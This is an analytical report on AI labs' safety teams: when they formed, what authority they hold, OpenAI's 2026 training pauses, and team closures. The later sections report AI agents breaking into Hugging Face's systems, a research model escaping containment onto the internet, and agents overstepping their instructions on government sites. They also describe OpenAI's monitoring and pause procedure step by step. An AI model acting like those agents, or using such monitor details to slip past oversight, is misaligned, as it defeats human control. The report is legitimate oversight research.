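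The table gives dates for six developers. AlphaGo was a program that played the board game Go, and Claude Code is an *agent* that carries out programming tasks largely by itself. The other products are language models or chatbots built on them. A catastrophic-risk team works on risks of very large-scale harm, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

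| Lab | Founded | First dedicated safety staff | First catastrophic-risk team | Capability milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Safety group, by July 2017 | A council on extreme risks; start unclear | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016; Gemini, December 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | One researcher, July 2016 | Superalignment, July 2023; Preparedness, October 2023 | GPT-2, February 2019; GPT-3, May 2020; ChatGPT, November 2022 |
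| Anthropic | Early 2021 | At or near the founding | Testing under way by July 2023; team's start unclear | Claude, March 2023; Claude Code, February 2025 |
| Meta | AI lab opened December 2013 | Responsible AI team, by 2021 | Unclear | Llama, February 2023 |
| xAI | July 2023 | Safety team, by August 2025 | Unclear | Grok, November 2023 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | R1, January 2025 |

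Several entries give only a date by which a team existed. These still put a limit on the lead:

lead ≥ date of the milestone − date by which the team existed

The true lead could be much longer, so these labs may have acted earlier than the table suggests.

### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in January 2014 for about $600 million. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that let DeepMind operate separately from Google, according to *DeepMind and Google*. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported that the ethics board would consider the dangers of AI. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a recent commentary, Hassabis also sold the company on condition that Google would not use its technology for military purposes.

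The founders wanted such terms because of their beliefs about AI, and Google agreed because, for a few months, they had something it wanted. No accident or law forced Google to accept. The Chicago physicists had similar leverage in 1942, when Compton could not build a reactor without them.

DeepMind's ethics board doesn't count as a safety function because outsiders could not tell whether it had any staff or could refuse anything. In January 2016 Hassabis told reporters that the board had convened, but DeepMind would not say who sat on it or what they discussed.

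DeepMind's AI safety group does count, but its start is hard to date. Business Insider reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined the group, but said it was unclear when the group had formed. AlphaGo had already beaten strong human players by the time of that report. The group existed by July 2017, when an OpenAI researcher mentioned it in an interview. It therefore started at most 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and possibly before that match. It started at least 77 months before Google DeepMind released its language model Gemini in December 2023.

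The new recruits were researchers. Leike wanted to know how to design or learn a good goal for an AI system, and how to give the system an incentive to act in people's interests. These questions are about future systems in general, and answering them is a different job from deciding whether a particular model is fit to release.

Google DeepMind now has two bodies closer to that second job. Its *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. The company calls the first council "longstanding" but gives no starting date for either.

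### OpenAI's safety team of two

On OpenAI's first day, 11 December 2015, its founders published a statement saying it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly" (OpenAI, 2015). A copy published the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) said AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website still has the warning about damage to society but no longer has the word "safely".

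The statement named a research director, a chief technology officer and seven other founding members, described as research engineers and scientists, but it gave nobody responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, who joined from Google in about July 2016, was the first person to take that on. OpenAI had therefore believed that safety mattered for about seven months before it employed anyone to work on it. When OpenAI introduced Amodei, it mentioned *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he had co-written on accidents in machine learning.

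*Team update*, by Tang, Clark and Brockman, announced that Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote that paper, had returned full-time in early 2017 after an internship. He led alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

In July 2017 Amodei said that he and Christiano were OpenAI's whole safety team, out of about 55 staff, and that a third person would join within weeks (Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). That share, a little under 4 percent, seems small for an organization whose early mission page gave its purpose as building "safe AGI". But Amodei said most colleagues supported the work, and some of them probably did safety research though it wasn't their main duty.

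The team's early work mattered a great deal later on. In 2017 Amodei, Christiano, Leike and others from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching a system a goal that is hard to write down. It works roughly like this:

1. The system tries a task in various ways.
2. People look at two short clips of its behavior and pick the better one.
3. A second program learns to predict which clip people would pick.
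4. The system practices until that program gives it high scores.

A version of this method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, later helped turn OpenAI's raw language models into ChatGPT. This is a good example of what a safety team can produce by starting early, but it is awkward because the team's invention also made the product more useful and so helped it spread.

Amodei had also hoped to study safety with Universe, a tool that let software play thousands of browser games. He wanted to train a system on one racing game and watch how it misbehaved in another. But the tool worked badly with machine learning, and by mid-2017 OpenAI was playing it down.

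Amodei compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to be harmless. He told Wiblin that he wasn't trying to slow AI progress and might even be speeding it up a little. He led the safety team only until 2018, then ran OpenAI's research more broadly, including the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Such a move would be unusual at NASA or in the Navy, because the person who had been in charge of safety became responsible for building the systems that might be unsafe.

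### Anthropic and the people who had built GPT-3

In December 2020 Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues. They included Tom Brown, who co-authored GPT-3, according to Longterm Wiki. Amodei founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and others from OpenAI, and *Timeline of AI safety* dates the company to 2021. Christiano left OpenAI around the same time as Amodei and started a separate research organization.

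Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company, and its founders' beliefs are the obvious trigger for its safety work. That work began about two years before the general release of its first product, Claude, in March 2023. This lead over a first product is among the longest in the table.

But several of Anthropic's founders had already shown what large language models could do. They were still at OpenAI when GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and Anthropic was founded more than half a year after that. Both figures are correct, because the company was new but the capability and many of the people were not.

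Anthropic is also hard to classify because it says that safety is its whole purpose, which makes it unclear which staff have safety as a main duty. Its founders also had to train competitive models, raise money and eventually sell a product, so it seems fair to count the researchers who worked on alignment from early on, but not the whole company. Similarly, putting the word "safe" in the name of Uber's self-driving unit would not have made its 1,000 staff a safety department.

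### Two new teams in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 5 July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Leike had moved from DeepMind to lead OpenAI's alignment work at about the time Amodei left.

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) presents OpenAI's new team mainly as preparation for AI systems much smarter than people, rather than as a response to ChatGPT. Human feedback works only if people can tell good behavior from bad, and they may be unable to do that with such systems. OpenAI thought one could arrive within the decade and might even lead to human extinction. The team gave itself four years to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, check its reliability, and use it to align stronger ones. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train badly behaved models and see whether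 it could detect them.

ChatGPT's success may still have affected the timing, by bringing in money and making fast progress easier to believe in, but the announcement doesn't support a stronger claim. The team wasn't entirely new, because some of its members came from what the announcement called "our previous alignment team". By July 2023, OpenAI had been doing alignment research for seven years.

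OpenAI also promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. A promise of computing power is a better sign of commitment than a title. OpenAI was a little more careful in its statement for a British government summit that autumn, saying it "planned" to dedicate 20 percent of what it had secured by June 2023 (OpenAI). The amount was fixed while OpenAI's total was growing. If the total grew fivefold, the same amount would be 4 percent of it.

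OpenAI's Preparedness team followed in October 2023, led by Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It would test models that OpenAI was about to finish, whereas Superalignment researched systems that didn't exist yet. The first list of dangers in OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* covered personalized persuasion, cyberattacks, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The team would also write a policy linking test results to protective measures.

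Here the labs' own documents suggest that outside pressure played a part. OpenAI's announcement mentions voluntary safety commitments that it and other leading labs had made in July, and presents its progress as a contribution to the British summit, where governments were going to discuss these risks. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, gave US senators a second reason. OpenAI had learned about safety mainly through *iterative deployment*, releasing increasingly strong systems and correcting the faults that appeared in use. For catastrophic risks, he wanted measurements and forecasts so that the company could prepare protections ahead of time, which makes sense because a company can't wait for a customer to make a biological weapon before learning about that risk.

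Chandler's work on ethics officers suggests some caution about an office created while a whole industry is under scrutiny, since companies in that position tend to create the post before they fund it properly. OpenAI's Preparedness team did start small. Mądry had been full-time at OpenAI for about six months, and the company was advertising two posts, according to DIGIT. A recruiting notice, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, named two early members besides him. But most teams start small, so the team's size doesn't show whether OpenAI was serious.

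### How the answer changes with the milestone

The next table gives the lead in months for OpenAI's first safety researcher and the two teams of 2023. It includes AlphaGo, though it was a rival's system, because it convinced many people that AI was moving faster than they had thought. Agents have no agreed starting date, so the table uses Anthropic's release of Claude Code.

| Milestone | First safety researcher (July 2016) | Superalignment (July 2023) | Preparedness (October 2023) |
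|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | −4 | −88 | −91 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | +31 | −53 | −56 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | +46 | −37 | −41 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | +76 | −7 | −11 |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | +103 | +20 | +16 |

Amodei's appointment came before every language model in the table. The two later teams were created after ChatGPT but before Claude Code. A critic can say that OpenAI released ChatGPT to millions of people before testing its models for catastrophic dangers was anyone's main job. OpenAI can reply that the testers were in place well over a year before agents became popular.

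I would give the second point slightly more weight if the danger comes mostly from what agents can do, and less if it comes from knowledge a chatbot can already supply.

### Which kind of safety work came first?

OpenAI began its safety work in stages, starting with alignment research in 2016. It made its concern about misuse public in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but at first withheld the full model. That decision doesn't show that OpenAI had a team working on misuse. The Superalignment announcement of July 2023 describes work on misuse, bias and disinformation as separate and continuing, so OpenAI already had people working on these problems by then. In October 2023, it created a team to test for catastrophic abilities.

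Security teams, meaning those that protect models from theft, are harder to date. The Preparedness announcement raised the question of what criminals might do with a stolen model, but answering that question is a different job from guarding the computers.

Anthropic tested its models sooner after building them. By July 2023, four months after Claude's general release, the company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts checking whether its models could supply harmful biological information.

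### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Meta had a Responsible AI team by 2021, at least 14 months before it released Llama. The team worked on problems such as fairness and privacy, so we can infer little from it about when Meta began to prepare for catastrophes.

In June 2026, Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a security startup, to test and improve its safety protocols (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*). One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, became a vice president reporting to Nat Friedman, a head of Meta's superintelligence lab, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Four months later, Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI recruits go, but that the lab remained focused on safety, alignment and "frontier risk" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). It is unclear who leads that work now.

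Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI (Beltran, 2025). By that November he had recruited Dan Hendrycks, who ran the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser (Fortune, 2023), but an outside adviser isn't a safety function. The company had a safety team by August 2025, when it published its first full risk framework, so it created the team no later than 21 months after releasing the chatbot Grok.

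Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, alleges in a lawsuit that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor rejected it. xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If Kim is right, a founder's belief in safety doesn't ensure that the work gets done, even when the founder is still in charge.

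Whether xAI still has a central safety team is in dispute. In February 2026 a former employee called safety "a dead org" there, and Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Some companies without an ethics officer gave a similar answer in Kamm's survey. The company, now SpaceXSI, still recruits for particular safety jobs. SpaceX's *Member of Technical Staff* advertises for an engineer to build safety systems for Grok's image and video tools, a dedicated role that mainly concerns misuse of one product.

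The Chinese company DeepSeek signed voluntary safety commitments with other Chinese developers in December 2024, a month before it released R1, but it is unclear whether it had a safety team at the time. According to Shortform (2026), the biographer Sebastian Mallaby, who met AI leaders in China, thinks investment in safety there challenges Western views. DeepSeek's entries may therefore be blank because outsiders know little about the company, and they aren't evidence that it has no safety staff.

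### Early research, later testing

OpenAI had people studying how AI might go wrong seven years before it had a team to test each new model for catastrophic abilities. This fits a pattern from the earlier cases quite well. Chicago's Health Division studied slow exposure to radiation from the start, while Los Alamos had nobody whose main job was to stop dangerous experiments done by hand. Research is easier to start early because two people can do it without interfering with anyone else's work. A team that evaluates releases needs a model to evaluate, and its findings may cost the company money.

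The gap may have done little harm. GPT-2's text was often incoherent, and a team testing in 2019 whether it could help someone make biological weapons would probably have found that it couldn't. But that team would have had four more years to develop its tests.

The pattern has exceptions. DeepMind's safety research group may have started after AlphaGo, its most famous early success. Anthropic was testing for biological dangers within months of its first general release, and xAI seems to have had no early safety research group, despite its founder's stated aim. The six labs also aren't independent cases. Leike worked at DeepMind before he led alignment at OpenAI, and Amodei led OpenAI's first safety team years before he helped found Anthropic, so a few people's beliefs explain much of the early record.

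Unlike those at NASA, the Navy and Uber, even the late teams were created before the kind of catastrophe they were meant to prevent. When OpenAI created Preparedness, no AI model had caused such a catastrophe. The closest parallel is the biologists, who also responded to a harm that nobody had seen.

### The five facts

| | OpenAI's first safety staff, 2016 | Anthropic's first safety staff, 2021 | OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023 |
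|---|---|---|---|
| *Milestone* | GPT-2, February 2019; ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-3, May 2020; Claude, March 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022; Claude Code, February 2025 |
| *Lead* | Plus 31 months over the first; plus 76 months over the second | Minus more than half a year over the first; plus about 2 years over the second | Minus 11 months over the first; plus 16 months over the second |
| *Trigger* | The founders' beliefs, and researchers who wanted to work on the problem | The beliefs of founders who had left OpenAI | Voluntary commitments, a government summit and concern about stronger models |
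| *Authority* | Advise: the team did research | Unclear at the start | Advise at the start: the team tested models and made recommendations |
| *Independence* | Low: the team's first leader went on to run the research it studied | Low: the same founders were responsible for safety and for building models | Low to moderate: a separate team, but inside the company whose models it tested |

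## What can AI lab safety teams stop, and how long do they last?

Safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test new models and advise on whether to go ahead, but executives make most of the final decisions. OpenAI halted part of its training for safety reasons twice in 2026, but hasn't said who ordered the halts. By the second halt, it had closed three teams that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Financial Times had reported the end of a fourth.

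### Who decides whether a model goes ahead?

All three labs publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the tests and safeguards the company says it will apply at different levels of model capability. The frameworks also specify, in varying detail, who makes the decisions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023 | Preparedness Framework, from 2023 | Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024 |
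| Who judges a model | Testing teams and the responsible scaling officer | Testing teams and a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Testing teams, then internal councils |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The chief executive or a delegate | Whichever council the company considers appropriate |
| Who can overrule them | The board of directors | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Unclear |
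| Authority of the safety function | Forbid, on paper | Between advise and require consultation | Delay, on paper |

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has the strongest formal position of the three. Under the version of the policy adopted in October 2024, the officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release a model, so the officer could presumably block one by refusing. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post that month, was also Anthropic's chief science officer. He didn't have much independence, because he helped run the research that produced the models he had to approve.

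At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation that the chief executive can reject. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also let the company's leaders decide without the group, so the group couldn't block a decision by delaying its review. The Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee of directors could delay a release until the company dealt with its concerns. Its members, including its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, serve part-time and depend on full-time staff to tell them about problems, as did members of the Reactor Safeguard Committee in the 1940s.

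Google DeepMind has published the least about its decisions. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability, one or more councils must approve the response plan. These may include the company's own two councils and another that covers all of Google. The company says it will release such a model only after one of the councils judges the safety case adequate. The councils therefore seem able to delay or even forbid a release, but outsiders don't know how they vote, whether they have ever refused, or who could overrule them. The company's chief operating officer has co-chaired one of the councils.

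None of these arrangements gives safety staff as secure a veto as the Navy's submarine safety office has.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Kaplan told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

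The revision also added requirements that Anthropic publish a plan for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models, and that outside experts review some of those reports.

The company's argument for the change is reasonable. If the most careful lab stops and the others continue, the least careful ones will build the most powerful systems, and the careful lab will lose its influence over them. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would do the company the most harm, which is when rivals are close behind. If the company will consider a delay only when it is ahead, its promise doesn't cover most of the situations in which anyone would need to hold the company to it.

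The change may also weaken the safety staff, even though it took away none of their formal power. If a rule requires a pause, a safety officer only has to show that the model has crossed the rule's threshold. Without the rule, the officer has to persuade colleagues that the model is dangerous enough to justify falling behind competitors. Engineers faced the same burden of proof before the Challenger launch.

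### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI kept a rule of this kind and had to apply it six months later. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. Staff had concluded this the night before.

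OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. It also voluntarily told the US government that the release would be late, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing down a model because of its hacking ability.

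A broader halt became public on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety.

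OpenAI said it slowed down because of the result of the Astra tests and an accident in July, when AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two reasons are hard to separate, since the accident came only weeks before the Astra decision and had already made OpenAI look careless. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the accident, though it had made them more urgent.

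Even so, the decision on Astra is good evidence for writing rules early. OpenAI published its framework about 32 months before it had a model that might be Critical, so when the test results came in, it didn't have to invent a threshold while a finished product waited for release, or wait for Astra to attack someone before acting. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

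It is less clear that OpenAI did everything the framework required. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical level while the company works out further protections, but OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new security rules. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that the remaining work was safe under the new rules. Both points may be right, but OpenAI was interpreting its own commitment, and no outsider had the power to overrule it.

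### Did safety staff order the pause?

OpenAI's announcement of the two-week pause uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the person or group that made the decision, or mention the board's Safety and Security Committee. The order may have come from the safety staff, from the chief executive, or from researchers who had seen the same evidence. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI's leaders were willing to stop, but it provides little evidence of what would have happened if the safety staff had wanted to stop and the leaders hadn't.

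The new monitoring procedure gives a clearer view of what safety staff can do. It works roughly like this:

1. Automatic detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators look at the model's actions and reasoning for signs such as unauthorized access or data theft.
3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors pick up something worrying.
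4. If the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

This is a real power to delay work, and it rightly requires the work to stop unless someone can show that it is safe. But the safety staff share the power with the researchers whose work they would interrupt, and OpenAI hasn't explained who can restart a run after a pause.

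OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Before July, OpenAI had monitored the training it considered riskiest and some internal uses of its models, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

In September OpenAI paused training again after a research model briefly gained limited access to the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story. Reuters dates this to 2 September, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) give 20 September. The Chinese report adds that the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. If so, the alert was well within OpenAI's 30-minute target.

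On 25 September OpenAI also disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October, after barring these models from the internet during training.

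Six days seems short for a lab to find a problem, fix it and check the fix. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI had become confident enough to continue, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. This doesn't show that OpenAI restarted too early, because the flaws may have been minor and the company had launched its own search for weaknesses.

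There is less evidence of such pauses at other labs. 北京商报 also reported that Anthropic, after security incidents of its own, had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. That report is the only source for the claim. Google DeepMind may have stopped projects that nobody outside the company heard of.

### How long OpenAI's teams lasted

OpenAI's safety teams have been less durable than its framework. The table covers four that existed between 2023 and 2026.

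| Team | Began | Ended | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| AGI Readiness | Unclear | October 2024 | Unclear |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | About 16 months |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Disputed: July 2026, or still running | At least 33 months |

OpenAI's Superalignment team had given itself four years to solve its problem. OpenAI closed the team and moved the remaining researchers into other teams after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent of its computing power that it promised the team.

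AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. It ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work independently. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. He was later lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal for outside auditors. Mission Alignment, a small group that promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity, closed after OpenAI made the group's leader chief futurist and moved the other members elsewhere.

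Neither of these two teams tested models or could stop a release, so closing them probably removed no formal authority. But it left OpenAI with fewer people who had time to raise uncomfortable questions. Two of the three closures followed the departure of a team's leaders, which suggests these teams depended heavily on particular people. The safety offices at NASA and in the Navy survived many changes of leadership, even when NASA's offices lost most of their influence.

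OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations in July 2026. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of that month and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*) that the company had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

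As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that senior staff in separate groups now handle the different risks. The two accounts differ only on whether people who report to the same executive still make up a team. By this report's definition, Jain's post is a safety function either way, because safety is its main duty. But there may no longer be a single group that looks at all of a model's catastrophic risks together.

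If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI split up the team about a week before the Astra decision, which relied on that team's framework. A written rule may therefore outlast the team that wrote it. But Anthropic's revision shows that a company can also drop a written rule while keeping the staff, so leaders who change their minds can remove either the rule or the team.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

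A safety function's independence depends partly on whether its staff can speak up without harming their careers. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026) that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures and broken the trust its work required.

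The researchers responded a week later by publishing a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

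OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't explain in detail what the researchers had done.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company with dangerous technology has good reason to control its secrets, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule as easily as anyone else. But even if OpenAI acted fairly, colleagues who don't know exactly what they are allowed to share may tell outside evaluators less. The three also feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Boeing's employees similarly distrusted its confidential reporting system, whether or not anyone had misused it.

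The case also shows the limits of OpenAI's internal checks. The company wrote the rules on sensitive information, investigated the suspected breach and decided the penalty. The remaining safety staff would have found a neutral body's verdict on the evidence more convincing, which would have helped OpenAI if its account is correct.

### Inside the development teams or apart from them?

OpenAI's July changes raise the old question of whether safety staff should work inside the teams that build the product. There are good arguments on both sides.

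One argument for putting them inside is that much of the work of making a model safe takes place during training, when researchers choose what behavior to reward, which tools the model can use and how to isolate it from other computers. Most of the safeguards that OpenAI added in August were changes to its training systems. Someone who sees only the finished model can recommend a delay but can't easily fix the model. People who work with a model every day also notice odd behavior sooner and know enough to tell a serious problem from a harmless one. Woods had the same concern about safety staff who are too far from daily work.

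A separate team that checks models only at release would also have missed the accident at Hugging Face, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing the models. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors look at how a company uses models internally.

The case for a separate team is that the people building a model want it to work. An embedded safety researcher has the same deadline as everyone else, probably has the same manager, and may have spent months on the safeguards under review. That researcher can give the model the benefit of the doubt without acting in bad faith. NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about the foam that hit Columbia and said very little.

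A separate team can also examine how risks combine, which was nobody's job at Uber. A lab could miss a dangerous combination if one group accepts a model's hacking ability because the model can't act alone for long, while another gives the model more freedom to act because it seems harmless. So Constantin's worry that no team at OpenAI now sees all the risks together is serious, though the head of safety could still do this if she has the staff and time.

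The first argument is a reason for the people who build safeguards to work with the developers, and the second is a reason for someone else to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. GAO made the same distinction between the two jobs when it criticized how NASA paid its safety staff. A lab could follow it fairly cheaply by keeping most of its safety researchers inside the research teams and giving a small group, with its own budget and access to the board, the power to hold up a training run or a release.

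OpenAI has part of this arrangement, since its Safety and Security Committee is outside management. But the committee needs full-time staff to look for problems on its behalf, and after the July merger it seems to depend largely on people inside the organization that trains the models.

### Are the labs drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the frontier labs are vulnerable to the normalization of deviance, the process by which NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. They identify four mechanisms that they consider common to past disasters, and find signs of each at the labs:

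- *Production pressure.* Labs compete with one another while the United States competes with China, so a test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle. Staff who want to wait have to win the argument against those who want to go ahead.
- *False assurance from past success.* When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, the company treats this as evidence that both the model and the tests were good. That makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, even though it is more capable.
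- *Structural secrecy.* Safety researchers, product managers and executives work in separate groups with different information. A team that attacks a model to find its weaknesses may write up what it found and have no power to change the decision.
- *Erosion of independent oversight.* The labs write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and enforce the results. They also employ most of the people who understand the technology well enough to check them.

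Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They think the problem is unusually hard for the labs because all four mechanisms operate at once in companies that are mostly not much more than ten years old.

Some of this fits the events of 2026. Until July, OpenAI left some runs unmonitored because it thought the danger lay elsewhere, and it took an accident for it to learn that it was wrong. But a company with limited resources could have done the same simply by guessing wrong. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". The resignations of safety researchers and the changes to the labs' policies could be signs of drift, or of organizations adapting to new evidence. The labs also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage,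 and several publish research on them.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two apart. If a lab is learning, it should change its policy when it discovers something new about safety. If it is drifting, it should loosen its policy in response to competitors. They haven't yet carried out this test, but a few of the changes already point in different directions:

| Change | What seems to have prompted it | Which explanation it fits |
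|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | Competition | Drift |
| Anthropic, February 2026: drops its promise to pause | Mainly competition | Drift |
| Anthropic, February 2026: adds regular risk reports and some outside review | Experience with the earlier policy | Learning |
| OpenAI, August 2026: stricter monitoring and isolation during training | An accident and the Astra tests | Learning |

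In these four changes, the labs relaxed their promises about what they would refuse to do under pressure and strengthened their procedures for monitoring and reporting. The pattern is worrying, although four changes are too few to settle the question and a lab can do both at the same time. Better monitoring is valuable, but NASA's experience with the O-rings suggests that it isn't enough if nobody outside the project can stop the work.

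The two pauses at OpenAI are some evidence against the gloomier reading that production pressure always wins, since the company put its largest training run on hold. But the pauses were brief, and OpenAI announced them when lawmakers and the public were already alarmed. A pause before any accident, with a rival about to overtake the company, would be much stronger evidence.

For organizations at risk of drift, Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report through a chain of command insulated from release dates, and that managers under pressure to ship be unable to overrule them. They also want companies to record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it upward by a separate route. Keeping these records would take little effort and would leave evidence of whether a lab listens to its safety staff. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could then read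 the records and interview the people involved, instead of relying on the company's public account.

### What the law requires

Until recently, a frontier lab could have closed all its safety teams without breaking any law written for AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changes this a little. Its full requirements apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how their internal governance ensures staff carry it out. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

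If an employee's job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, the law bars the company from punishing them for reporting a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. These protections don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so a researcher who takes a concern there may have to rely on the company's goodwill.

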